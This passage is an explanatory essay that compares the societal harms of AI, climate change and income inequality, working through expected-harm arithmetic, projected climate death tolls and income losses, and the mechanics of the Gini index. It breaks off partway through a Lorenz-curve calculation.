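# Is AI a smaller problem than climate change and income inequality? How to rank AI against other global problems

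## What the claim says and what must be fixed before it can be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI), climate change and income inequality compete for public money, skilled people and political attention. Some people think AI poses smaller risks to society than climate change and growing income inequality do, while others put AI first. All three could be *societal-scale risks*, which are possible harms large enough to affect a whole society or the world rather than particular users or firms. A virus designed with an AI system that spread across continents would be a societal-scale harm, but a chatbot quoting one customer the wrong fare would not.

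### The dispute since 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories wanted the world to treat the risk of human extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

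They did not mention climate change, but that shows little about how they ranked it against AI. "Alongside" puts AI level with the other risks, not above them, and the two risks they named were only examples. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the climate scientist Alan Robock both signed. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center listed climate scientists among the professions in the coalition.

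The omission still drew a reply on the same day. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. The pandemic was still going on, the invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and catastrophic climate change had "very likely already begun". They thought extinction from AI was less pressing, partly because the signatories were not shutting down the data centres, as anyone should who believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. They concluded that the danger was some way off and depended on a scientific advance that nobody could date, and that the harms AI already does should come first.

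Recent events have weakened that inference from conduct. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 with a warning about extinction, and that Evan Hubinger, another researcher at the company, put the probability that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10%. People can evidently hold that belief and keep working in the industry. The essayist still distrusts the estimate, but objects more to journalists who treat people inside the industry as the experts and ignore its critics.

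In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made a longer case against the 2023 statement, arguing that AI is unlikely to cause extinction. A superintelligent AI system could dispense with people only if mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories were fully automated, and people could intervene at each step towards such an economy. Funding, research time and legislative time are also finite. Society spends little on deflecting asteroids because a strike is improbable and other problems, such as climate change, are more pressing. Richards and colleagues would treat extinction from AI in a similar way. They also feared that alarm about extinction would distract from present problems, but Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, did not find that effect in survey experiments on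 AI.

The checkpoints are a fair reason to expect some warning, but they matter more for deciding when to act than for judging how much is at stake. Richards and colleagues also gave no figure for "extremely unlikely", and one chance in a thousand would lead to a very different ranking from one in a billion.

Neither reply supports the view that AI as a whole is a small problem. Both sets of writers objected to making extinction the priority, and both thought AI's present harms were serious. Lazar and colleagues were sure that AI would make inequality worse, so anyone who cites them to rank inequality above AI has to explain whether that harm counts as part of the AI problem or the inequality problem.

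In the essay *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, Chatonsky (2026) makes the opposite complaint. He argues that climate change and the loss of human control over AI are both civilisation-scale risks, but that governments and companies take only climate change seriously. Climate change has an international scientific panel, a treaty and hundreds of billions of dollars, while for AI he finds a handful of underfunded national institutes and some voluntary commitments. Chatonsky, a company director who invests in AI firms, accepts that climate change is the stronger *known* risk. He would act on both because he thinks the worst outcome from AI is worse and could come sooner.

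By September 2026 the comparison had reached the general press. In *هل تفوّق الذكاء الاصطناعي على التغير المناخي في تهديد البشرية بالفناء؟* ("Has AI overtaken climate change as a threat to human survival?"), the journalist Chico Harlan quoted the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, who considers AI the greater threat to human survival. He also quoted Leah Stokes, a professor of environmental policy in California, who complained that AI was taking up all the attention while climate change was already killing people, and cited that summer's heatwaves in Europe.

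### Three meanings of "smaller"

Ord and Stokes could both be right. He was speaking of the end of humanity and she of deaths this year. "AI is a smaller problem than climate change" can express any of three claims:

- AI does less harm now.
- AI will do less expected harm over some stated period.
- The next dollar does less good if someone spends it on AI than if someone spends it on climate change.

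*Expected harm* is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, summed over the possibilities:

expected harm = p₁ × h₁ + p₂ × h₂ + …

A 10% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 90% chance of none make 100 expected deaths.

Two invented problems show how one of the three claims can be true while another is false. Problem A kills a million people every year. Problem B kills nobody today but has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people within twenty years.

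| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths this year | 1 million | 0 |
| Expected deaths over 20 years | 20 × 1 million = 20 million | 1% × 8 billion = 80 million |
| Expected deaths that the next $1 billion prevents | 100,000 | 0.0005 percentage points × 8 billion = 40,000 |

B is the smaller problem today but four times as large as A in expectation. Even so, the next billion does more good if spent on A. The last row is also the most sensitive to its assumptions, because it depends on a change in B's probability that nobody can measure directly. If the same billion lowered that probability by 0.01 of a percentage point, it would prevent 800,000 expected deaths, eight times as many as it would if spent on A.

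Real authors split along the same lines. Chatonsky grants that climate change is better established but still wants more effort on AI. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024), a medical ethics paper, calls it a plausible assumption that nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant infections are each at least as likely as AI to end or cripple civilisation. It concludes that the response to AI should be in proportion to the response to those other dangers. The paper gives no estimate to support the assumption, and Ord's ranking contradicts it. The careers charity 80,000 Hours disagrees with both the assumption and the conclusion. Its article *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* ranks the challenges of advanced AI first among the world's problems because of their scale, urgency and neglect.

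The claim about the next dollar concerns *marginal value*, which is the good done by the next unit of money or work, as opposed to the size of the whole problem. A village's second fire engine does less good than its first, even though the danger of fire is the same. Marginal value is the product of three quantities. *Size* (also called "scale" or "importance") is how much better the world would be if people solved the problem. Ending a disease that takes 40 million years of healthy life a year is worth twice as much as ending one that takes 20 million. *Tractability*, or "solvability", is the share of a problem that a given proportional increase in resources would solve. If doubling the budget removes 5% of one problem and 1% of another, the first is five times as tractable. *Neglectedness* is how few resources already go to a problem, and so how large a proportional increase one more dollar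 or worker makes. Ten million dollars is a 10% increase for a field that spends $100 million and a 0.001% increase for one that spends $1 trillion.

The asteroid comparison looks weaker in these terms. The low probability of a strike makes the expected harm small, but the next dollar for deflecting asteroids could still be well spent, because when little has been spent on a problem, the cheapest useful work may not have been done yet.

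### Very bad outcomes and units of harm

*Tail risk* is the part of a risk that comes from improbable but very bad outcomes. If a dam leaks a little in most years and collapses in one year out of ten thousand, nearly all the danger to the town below comes from the collapse. The extreme case is an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An irreversible seizure of power by AI systems would be an existential catastrophe, but a war that killed a tenth of humanity would not be if the survivors rebuilt.

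The philosopher Huw Price (2024) states in *Big bang, low bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it needs to be before people can safely ignore it. We can quantify this rule using expected deaths. If a government ignores any danger with fewer than 1,000 expected deaths a year, it can ignore a disaster that would kill 10,000 people only if the annual probability is below 10%. For a disaster that would kill eight billion, the limit is 1,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000, or one in eight million a year. Calling extinction from AI "very unlikely" is far from enough to show that its probability is below that limit.

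Richards and colleagues object that this kind of arithmetic resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of eternal damnation, however slight, makes belief in God the rational choice. If one treats extinction as an infinite loss, any probability of it above zero outweighs every ordinary problem. They are right about infinite losses, but the deaths of everyone now alive would be a finite loss of about eight billion lives, so the probability still matters. The comparison to Pascal's wager holds only if one also counts an unlimited number of future people, which is a separate decision.

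Deaths are a crude measure because a problem can ruin health or livelihoods while killing few people. Counting the *healthy life years* lost, meaning years of life in full health, combines deaths and illness in one measure. Someone who dies at 60 but would otherwise have lived in full health to 80 loses 20 healthy life years. Someone who lives for ten years with an illness that takes away a quarter of full health loses 2.5.

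Economists convert deaths into money with the *value of a statistical life*, the sum a society is willing to spend on small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $50 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $5 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $5 million. Richer societies are willing to spend more, so counting harm in dollars gives more weight to deaths in rich countries, unlike counting it in healthy life years.

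Mixed units can mislead even within one study. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, gives more than one million deaths and more than $100 billion in damage as examples of a "catastrophic" outcome. If a life is valued at $5 million, a million deaths equal $5 trillion, fifty times the financial threshold. Both thresholds are also far below an existential catastrophe, since a million people are one in eight thousand of the people alive.

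The *Gini index* measures how unequally a population shares its income. It runs from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all of it, though some publications use a scale of 0 to 100. Incomes are more unequal in a country at 0.45 than in one at 0.25, but the index doesn't measure harm. Most of the difficulty lies in converting the wider gap into healthy years lost.

### Choices to make before measuring

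The scope of each term must be fixed first, because "AI", "climate change" and "income inequality" each cover several problems. Chatonsky takes AI risk to mean the loss of human control. MIT asked its experts about 24 risks, including fraud, discrimination, job losses and environmental harm. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of possible causes, describes three routes from AI to global catastrophe: more destructive warfare, faster progress in dangerous sciences such as biotechnology, and the loss of control over a system with superhuman abilities. Comparing the narrowest version of AI risk with the broadest version of climate change, or the reverse, decides the result in advance.

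Estimates of AI risk also cover very different periods. MIT's experts looked ahead to 2030 and Hubinger considered the next decade, while Chatonsky says the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave a 10–20% chance of extinction within thirty years. If the risk is the same every year, a probability P over n years implies an annual probability of 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). Ten per cent over ten years is then about 1.05% a year, and 10–20% over thirty years is 0.35–0.74% a year. The first annual risk is 1.4 to 3 times the second, although the two estimates sound alike.

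A short time horizon ranks steadily damaging problems higher, because it leaves out most of the warming still to come and any AI disaster that arrives late. An essay in Time disputed the claim that advanced AI is too remote to worry about. It pointed out that people in climate debates routinely consider effects twenty years ahead, and that twenty years is little time to build the global institutions AI would need. Climate projections conventionally run to 2100, so that year is a convenient end point for all three problems.

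A *baseline* is the course of events against which one measures a harm or the benefit of action. According to Harlan, earlier climate projections allowed for about 4°C of warming above pre-industrial levels, and scientists now expect about 2.6°C on current policies. Using the earlier path as the baseline credits past policy with preventing 1.4°C, whereas using current policies counts only what is left to prevent, so the problem looks smaller because people have worked on it. For AI, MIT asked for two sets of judgements, one assuming no new AI-specific safeguards and one assuming cost-effective efforts. The baseline for inequality is harder to choose. "Rising inequality" suggests a comparison with some earlier year, while "inequality" suggests a comparison with a more equal society, which usually makes the measured harm much larger.

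An estimate of the harm from AI can be gross or net of its benefits. Gross harm is the better measure for ranking problems, because the aim is to remove the harm and keep the benefits. Hardly anyone subtracts the heat, transport and industry that fossil fuels brought from the damage of climate change. The choice matters because AI might not be a problem at all once its benefits are subtracted. Jecker and colleagues point to faster drug discovery and two new antibiotics, and they think very large benefits are at least as likely as very large harms. If a policy would give up some of the benefits, as a pause in AI development would, that loss is a drawback of the policy.

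The last choice is whose losses to count. Ord, whom Jecker and colleagues quote, argues that neglecting the millions of future generations privileges a tiny minority of humanity. Jecker and colleagues reply that people who never exist are not wronged, and that concern for the far future can take resources from today's poor. Counting future generations hardly changes the loss from a heatwave or a low wage, but it can multiply the loss from extinction many times over, so a ranking that depends on counting them should also be given with those generations left out.

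### The three problems in matched form

Even with all this settled, the three problems differ in kind. Inequality is a present condition that researchers can observe in income data. Climate change is already doing damage, gets worse as emissions accumulate, and carries a tail risk of more extreme warming. AI does some harm today, but the case for ranking it first rests mostly on forecasts. Jecker and colleagues stress that forecasters of extinction from AI have no past cases to work from, unlike forecasters of asteroid strikes. The missing record is a reason to use wide ranges, not to enter zero or whatever number the most worried expert prefers.

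The table uses gross harm throughout. "Now" means the latest year with data, and "later" means the period to 2100. Every person who lives in that period counts equally, wherever they live. The table lists the loss of people who would never be born on a separate line.

| | Income inequality | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Lost health and wellbeing from unequal incomes, within and between countries | Losses from human-caused warming, such as heat deaths, storms and failed crops; not air pollution from the same fuels | Losses from misuse, accidents, concentrated power and loss of control; effects on incomes and emissions entered once, separately |
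| Baseline for the size of the harm | The same total income, shared more evenly | No human-caused warming | The same AI capabilities without the misuse or failures |
| Expected course to 2100 | Present tax and spending policies | Present climate policies, with about 2.6°C of warming | Present safeguards and rules, with no new ones |
| Kind of problem | Present condition | Worsening process with a tail | Mostly a forecast, with some present harm |
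| Main uncertainty | How much harm a given gap in incomes does | How far warming goes and how well people adapt | Whether a disaster happens at all, and how soon |

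## Measuring the harm from climate change

Researchers estimate the harm from climate change in steps. They start with a path of future emissions and estimate how much it would warm the planet. Next they estimate the physical effects of that warming, such as hot days and failed rains, and then how many people those effects would kill and how much income they would destroy. An error in an early step carries into the later ones, so an estimate of deaths or lost income means little unless the reader knows which warming path it is based on.

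DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate, is an example of how the first step works. *The global temperature-related mortality impact of earlier decarbonization* explains that in the 2016 version, income per person grows by 2.1% a year until 2050, while the carbon emitted per dollar of output falls by 1.5% a year. Emissions per person therefore rise by about 0.6% a year, and total emissions rise faster because the population also grows. By 2100, temperatures are 4.1°C above pre-industrial levels. One of the best-known estimates of deaths from climate change is based on this scenario, but current policies lead to much less warming.

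### How much warming to expect

In the October 2026 edition of its annual Emissions Gap Report, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) projects up to 2.8°C of warming by 2100 if present policies continue, and more after that. The Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that countries would limit warming to 2.6°C if they kept their current pledges and made similar efforts afterwards, and to about 2.1°C if they also met their net-zero targets.

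Harlan gave 2.6°C for current policies. Part of the difference from UNEP's figure may come from how the two are defined. In earlier editions of its report, UNEP gave the level that warming had a two-in-three chance of staying below, and a level with even odds would be lower.

A rough calculation gives nearly the same answer as UNEP's models. Five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate come to about 200 billion tonnes and raise peak warming by around 0.1°C. The world has already warmed by roughly 1.4°C, as Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century* notes, and about fifteen five-year periods remain before 2100:

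1.4°C + 15 × 0.1°C = 2.9°C

Current policies therefore lead to about as much warming as holding emissions at today's level would. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that total greenhouse gas emissions have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, down from 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015. In 2025 they were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, slightly less than in 2024. The UNEP summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) gives a margin of error of 5.5 billion tonnes, so nobody can yet say whether emissions have peaked.

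The projections also change from year to year, partly because of new policies and partly because of revised methods and data. UNEP (2025) lowered its projection for current policies from 3.1°C to 2.8°C. It attributed two-thirds of the improvement to updated policies and new pledges, and the rest to changes in method. The 2026 projection for current policies is still 2.8°C, but the projection if countries keep their pledges rose from 2.3–2.5°C to 2.6°C. Anne Olhoff, who co-wrote the report, told reporters that this was because of the United States' withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement and upward revisions to past emissions.

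Warming could also turn out well above 2.8°C, because scientists are unsure how strongly the climate responds to a given amount of carbon dioxide. *ONZ bije na alarm* (GeekWeek, 2026), a Polish news article, puts the chance of warming above 3.4°C at 10%.

### Deaths today

The Lancet Countdown, an international project that tracks the health effects of climate change, estimates that heat killed an average of 540,800 people a year from 2016 to 2023. It attributes about 369,900 of those deaths, or 68%, to human-caused warming. In 2023, the worst year, heat killed 710,000 people. Climate change accounted for 71.5% of those deaths, or about 508,000, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Climate change puts SA's young and old at greater risk* (2026).

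Ollie Jay of the University of Sydney described the method in The Straits Times' *Climate change must be declared 'global health emergency'*. The researchers compiled the deaths from heat and subtracted those that would have happened without climate change. The three million deaths the newspaper reports over the eight years must be those due to climate change alone, as in The Pulse of NH's *Climate change is a 'global health emergency' and the harms are accelerating* (2026). The newspaper instead gives three million as the total number of heat deaths and attributes 68% of them to climate change. But the yearly average of 540,800 heat deaths adds up to 4.3 million over eight years, while the average of 369,900 due to climate change adds up to just under three million.

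The Lancet Countdown estimates that air pollution from fossil fuels kills another 2.73 million people a year. Adding those deaths would make the toll more than eight times as large, but they come from breathing smoke and soot and would happen even if carbon dioxide did not warm the planet. Advocates of cutting fossil fuel use can fairly count preventing these deaths as a benefit, but the deaths are not harm from warming.

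Warming also prevents some deaths from cold, which the Lancet Countdown's heat figure does not subtract. Zhao and colleagues (2021) attributed about 4.6 million deaths a year worldwide to cold and 489,000 to heat. The prevented deaths belong in the calculation because they are an effect of warming itself, unlike the heating and transport that people got from burning fossil fuels.

The World Health Organization (WHO) counts a different set of causes. Its current projection, made in 2014, is about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050. Child undernutrition accounts for 95,000 of them, malaria for 60,000, diarrhoea for 48,000 and heat among older people for 38,000. The Lancet Countdown's estimate for heat is already almost ten times the WHO's, which shows how much the result can depend on the method. Studies of temperature leave out the other three causes, which total 203,000 deaths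 a year, so the WHO projection is more useful for those.

### Deaths up to 2100

Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, added temperature-related deaths to the DICE model. He fitted a curve to published estimates of how temperature affects death rates, then used it to project deaths along the model's warming path. With 4.1°C of warming, he projected 83 million *excess deaths* between 2020 and 2100, meaning deaths that come earlier than they would have without climate change. If the world held warming to 2.4°C, the total would be 9 million.

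The totals differ so much because annual deaths climb steeply once warming passes 2°C. Below that level, warming causes around 100,000 excess deaths a year. Above it, each further fraction of a degree adds more deaths than the last, and the number passes four million a year at 4°C. Most of the 83 million deaths therefore occur late in the century.

Current policies fall between Bressler's two paths. If total deaths rise with a fixed power of the warming in 2100, his totals imply a power of about 4.1, and the toll at 2.8°C is:

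9 million × (2.8 ÷ 2.4)^4.1 ≈ 17 million

A straight line between the two totals would give 26 million, but it ignores the bend in the curve.

Bressler also estimated that, on the 4.1°C path, every 4,434 extra tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020, roughly the lifetime emissions of 3.5 Americans, cause one excess death by 2100. His high estimate is three times as many deaths per tonne. His low estimate is below zero, meaning that the extra emissions would save lives on balance, but he placed it below the 10th percentile of the range, so it is improbable.

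*Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change* (Carleton, Nath and colleagues, 2022) uses death records rather than earlier studies to measure how much a day at each temperature changes the death rate. According to a summary by Mirova, an investment firm, the records cover 40 countries with 38% of the world's population, and the paper uses them to project deaths in 24,378 regions. In the Climate Impact Lab's summary, a day averaging above 35°C kills four people per million and a day below −4°C kills three. If a city of ten million had ten more of the hot days and ten fewer of the cold ones, it would have 400 more deaths from heat and 300 fewer from cold, or 100 more deaths overall.

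Carleton and colleagues project that, with very high emissions, climate change would raise the world's death rate in 2100 by about 73 per 100,000. In a world of ten billion people, that is 7.3 million deaths a year, compared with 4.6 million a year at the end of Bressler's 4.1°C path. Carleton's projection also assumes slow growth in poor countries, which leaves more people without protection from the heat. Both assumptions raise the death toll, and warming on that scale looks unlikely given UNEP's latest figures.

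In the same scenario, the world average combines a rise of 106.7 deaths per 100,000 people in low-income countries with a fall of 25.2 in high-income ones, where people can afford to adapt and many places are now cold. Carleton and colleagues put the damage from deaths at $36.6 for each extra tonne of carbon dioxide, but the middle half of their estimates runs from −$7.8 to $73.0, so, like Bressler, they cannot rule out a small net saving of lives.

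Their uncertainty covers only deaths that temperature causes directly. Bressler left out infectious diseases and wars because they are harder to quantify, and he told SciTechDaily that his total could "be a vast underestimate". The WHO's figures include 203,000 extra deaths a year from undernutrition, malaria and diarrhoea. If that rate continued until 2100, it would add about 15 million deaths, nearly as many as the 17 million from temperature. This is probably too high, because it assumes poor countries make no further progress against the three causes.

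### Lost income

The Lancet Countdown estimates that heat led to the loss of 573 billion potential hours of work in 2025, worth $1.07 trillion, or slightly under 1% of the world's output. The loss was 3.9% of output in South-East Asia and 0.2% in Europe. Unlike the death toll, these figures include losses that would have occurred without climate change.

Projections for 2100 differ far more. Nordhaus surveyed published damage estimates for the 2016 version of DICE, added a quarter for effects they had missed, and arrived at a simple formula in which *T* is warming in degrees:

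share of income lost = 0.236% × *T*²

At 2.8°C that is 1.9%. Howard and Sterner (2017), in *Few and Not So Far Between*, argued that surveys of this kind counted some estimates more than once and gave too much weight to studies that omitted important damages. After correcting for both, they estimated a loss of 7–8% at 3°C, excluding catastrophes. If damage again rises with the square of warming, the loss is 6–7% at 2.8°C.

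Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, reached a much higher figure by measuring how world output changes when the whole planet has a hot year. Earlier statistical studies compared countries, measuring how output changed when one country had a hotter year than usual. Globally hot years bring more extreme heat, drought and storms than local hot spells do, and comparisons between countries miss any loss that all of them share. Bilal and Känzig found that a 1°C rise in global temperature lowers world output by about 12%. Compounded over 2.8°C, this implies a loss of 30% (1 − 0.88^2.8).

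That extension goes well beyond Bilal and Känzig's evidence. The yearly swings in global temperature that they studied were a fraction of a degree, and people may adapt to slow warming in ways they can't adapt to one hot year. Bilal and Känzig also had only about sixty years of data on a single world economy, so a few warm years that coincided with recessions could distort the result, although they tried to control for other shocks. Still, their method captures worldwide effects that DICE may miss, and their estimate is a reasonable upper figure.

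Much of the disagreement is over whether heat lowers the *level* of output or its *growth*. If heat cuts a farm's harvest by 1% every year, the farm stays 1% poorer than it would have been. But if heat also reduces investment and slows growth by a quarter of a percentage point a year, the loss builds up to about 17% after 75 years. The two effects are hard to tell apart in short records because they look almost alike in the first few years.

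Even under the high estimate, people in 2100 would be richer on average than they are today. With growth of 2% a year, income per person would be 4.3 times its present level by 2100. A 7% loss would reduce that to 4.0 times, and a 30% loss to 3.0 times. These averages are a poor measure of the harm to particular people, such as a farmer whose land has become too hot to work.

The most publicised recent estimate failed altogether. In *The economic commitment of climate change*, Kotz, Levermann and Wenz (2024) studied more than 1,600 regions over forty years. They concluded that climate change would make world income 19% lower by 2049 than it would otherwise be, a loss of $38 trillion a year, regardless of emissions in the meantime. The paper appeared in *Nature*, and a network of central banks built its results into the scenarios that banks use to test their exposure to climate change.

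In 2025 Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang repeated the analysis while leaving out one country at a time. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss in 2100 under high emissions fell from 62% to 23%. Uzbekistan's economic data for 1995 to 1999 were faulty, and the statistical model had attributed false swings in output to the weather. The original analysis also understated the uncertainty by treating neighbouring regions as more independent than they are. After correcting both faults, the original authors still found a loss of 17% by the middle of the century, but the range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. They retracted the paper in December 2025 because the changes were too large for a correction.

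The retraction shows how fragile the figure for 2100 was, but it doesn't show that climate damage is small, since the central figure for mid-century barely changed after correction. Anyone can test a new estimate the same way, by checking whether it holds when any single country is removed from the data. The corrected figure would need a new review before it could serve as a central estimate.

Income figures also leave out most of the harm from deaths. In DICE, deaths account for less than 5% of the damage. When Bressler added his estimate of the death toll, the model's *social cost of carbon*, the harm in dollars from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, rose from $37 to $258. The new figure ranged from $135 to $789 depending on the value he gave to a year of life.

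### Extreme warming

Because deaths rise steeply with temperature, even a one-in-ten chance of warming above 3.4°C adds substantially to expected deaths. The power rule fitted to Bressler's totals gives about 38 million deaths at 3.4°C, more than twice the toll at 2.8°C, so that chance adds at least 3.8 million expected deaths.

Kemp and colleagues (2022) argued in *Climate Endgame* that researchers have neglected outcomes worse than this. They searched the UN climate science panel's reports and found much more about warming of 2°C or less than about warming of 3°C or more. They were most worried about famine, extreme weather, war and disease, and about how one could trigger another. For example, a drought in several grain-growing regions might lead to export bans, then to hunger and the fall of governments. Studies that add up separate damages would not include the final toll. They also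 reported that two billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with about 30 million now.

Burgess and colleagues replied that, if anything, scientists had overused extreme scenarios. Hundreds of studies, like the one by Carleton and colleagues, assume emissions far above the current path. Both criticisms can be right, because researchers have often studied what very high emissions would do to crops or death rates, but seldom how societies might break down at 3°C.

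The idea that climate change could cause human extinction has little support among climate scientists. Kemp and colleagues wanted researchers to investigate it but did not claim that it was likely. Warming would have to go far beyond any current projection for heat alone to cause extinction. Sherwood and Huber (2010) calculated that about 7°C of warming would make some regions too hot and humid for people to survive outdoors, and that it would take 11–12°C to do the same to most of the places where people now live. Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at about one in a thousand over the next hundred years. A chain of famine and war could still kill a large part of humanity without causing extinction, and nobody has a well-founded probability for that.

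### Low, central and high figures

Bressler's two paths give the low and high figures for deaths, and the estimate for current policies lies between them. The true number could be below the low figure, because warming might save more lives than it takes. The high figure could also be reached with less than 4.1°C of warming. On the cooler path, Bressler's high estimate of deaths per tonne is 4.9 times his central one. If the same ratio held for total deaths, the 17 million deaths at 2.8°C would become about 83 million, the same as the high figure. All three figures count only deaths that temperature causes directly.

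The income figures are all for 2.8°C of warming, so they differ only in the estimated damage from a given amount of warming. Each is the income lost in 2100 alone, compared with a world without human-caused warming.

| | Figure | Warming by 2100 | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, low | 9 million | 2.4°C | 2020–2100 | Bressler, strong climate policy |
| Deaths, central | 17 million | 2.8°C | 2020–2100 | Power rule fitted to Bressler's two totals |
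| Deaths, high | 83 million | 4.1°C | 2020–2100 | Bressler, high emissions |
| Income, low | 2% | 2.8°C | The year 2100 | Nordhaus's formula |
| Income, central | 7% | 2.8°C | The year 2100 | Howard and Sterner, scaled from 3°C |
| Income, high | 30% | 2.8°C | The year 2100 | Bilal and Känzig, extended from 1°C |

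## Measuring the harm from inequality with the Gini index

Statisticians can measure income inequality without the long chain of models needed for climate change. Estimating how much health and wellbeing people lose because of inequality is harder, and most attempts start from the Gini index.

### How the index works

Imagine two villages of five people each. In village A the yearly incomes, in thousands of dollars, are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. In village B they are 1, 1, 4, 5 and 9. Both villages have a total income of 20 and a mean of 4. Lining up the villagers from poorest to richest and adding up their incomes along the line gives these shares:

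| Poorest … of villagers | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of income, village A | 5% | 15% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
| Share of income, village B | 5% | 10% | 30% | 55% | 100% |

A graph of these shares is called a *Lorenz curve*. If everyone had the same income, the poorest 20% would receive 20% of the total, the poorest 40% would receive 40%, and the curve would be a straight diagonal. Unequal incomes make it sag below the diagonal. The Gini index is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by 0.5, the whole area under the diagonal.

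The area under village A's curve consists of five strips, each 0.2 wide. Multiplying the width by the average height of each strip gives:

0.2 × (0.025 + 0.10 + 0.225 + 0.40 + 0.75) = 0.30

Gini = (0.5 − 0.30) ÷ 0.5 = 0.40

The same number comes from comparing every person with every other. If *n* people have incomes *x* with a mean of *μ*, then:

Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2n²μ)

Village A has ten pairs of people, and the gaps between their incomes add up to 40. The formula counts each pair twice, which makes 80. Dividing 80 by 2 × 25 × 4, or 200, again gives a Gini of 0.40. The Gini is half the average income gap between two people picked at random, divided by the mean income.

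Village B's gaps also add up to 40, so its Gini is 0.40 too. But the poorest two people have 10% of the income in B and 15% in A, and the richest person in A has half of the village's income. Shimonovich, Campbell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Causal Assessment of Income Inequality on Self‐Rated Health and All‐Cause Mortality* that a transfer from the richest to the poorest can change the index by the same amount as a shift within the middle. They add that researchers often get different Ginis for the same place because they define income or households differently.

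The index also doesn't measure how rich a society is. If everyone in village A earned ten times as much, the Gini would still be 0.40, even though the poorest person would now have what the richest had before. *Combining Income Growth with Inequality Reduction Benefits Everyone* (Lønborg and Yonzan, 2026) gives an example of two people who earn $10 and $20. If both get a 10% raise, the gap between them widens to $11 but the Gini stays at 0.17. If each gets an extra $10 instead, the Gini falls to 0.10 even though the gap is still $10. So people who care about the gap in dollars can see inequality growing while the Gini stays flat. The Gini can even fall while everyone gets poorer, if the rich lose a larger share of their income, which Lønborg and Yonzan note happened in some countries during the COVID-19 pandemic.

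### Is inequality rising?

Inequality within some rich countries rose sharply in the 1980s. Shimonovich and colleagues report that between 1979 and 1990, the Gini index rose from 0.25 to 0.34 in the United Kingdom and from 0.36 to 0.41 in the United States. *Socioeconomic Disparities and Health* (Kondo, 2012) reports that the gap between rich and poor had grown over two decades in more than three-quarters of the countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

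The World Bank counts an economy as highly unequal if its Gini is above 0.40. The number of such economies worldwide fell from 72 in 1995 to 43 in 2024, out of 169 with data. The count changes if a country's Gini falls from 0.41 to 0.39, but it misses Britain's much larger rise, which did not cross the threshold. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) adds that one in five people live in a highly unequal economy.

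Inequality among all the people of the world includes the gaps between countries as well as those within them, so it can fall even when every country becomes more unequal. Suppose a poor country has two people who each earn 2, and a rich country has two people who each earn 20. The Gini within each country is 0, and the Gini for all four people is 0.41. If the incomes then change to 6 and 10 in the poor country and 20 and 24 in the rich one, both countries have become more unequal, but the Gini for all four people has fallen to 0.27.

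Something similar has happened as incomes in Asia have caught up. Brookings' *The present and future of global inequality* finds that differences within countries now make up more than half of worldwide inequality in spending. The within-country share also grows when the gaps between countries shrink, so this doesn't mean that the typical country has become more unequal.

The World Inequality Lab's *Global Economic Inequality* (2026), the opening chapter of its World Inequality Report, covers income and wealth. The table combines its figures with the World Bank's count and Brookings' spending data. The figure for the richest 0.001% is from the Lab's *Executive Summary* (2026).

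| Series | Earlier | Latest | Inequality on this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economies with a Gini above 0.40 | 72 (1995) | 43 (2024) | Down |
| Poorest half's share of world income | 6% (1980) | 8% (2025) | Down |
| Richest 10%'s share of world income | 52% (1980) | 53% (2025) | Slightly up |
| Richest 0.1%'s share of world income | 6% (1980) | 8% (2025) | Up |
| Poorest half's share of world spending | 7% (2000) | 12% (2025) | Down |
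| Richest 0.001%'s share of world wealth | Almost 4% (1995) | Over 6% (2025) | Up |

The income rows show trends in different directions because incomes in the middle grew more slowly than incomes at both ends. Since 1980, the incomes of the poorest half have grown by 1.8% a year and those of the richest 0.1% have grown faster, while the world average has grown by 1.1%. For some people in between, incomes grew by less than 1% a year.

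The World Inequality Lab concludes that income inequality is increasing. That is true of the very top since 1980, and of the whole distribution since 1820, when the poorest half had 14% of world income. Its figures don't show an overall increase since 1980, however. A rough Lorenz curve for 2025 passes through 8% of income at the poorest half and 47% at the poorest nine-tenths:

area = 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.275 + 0.1 × 0.735 = 0.2035

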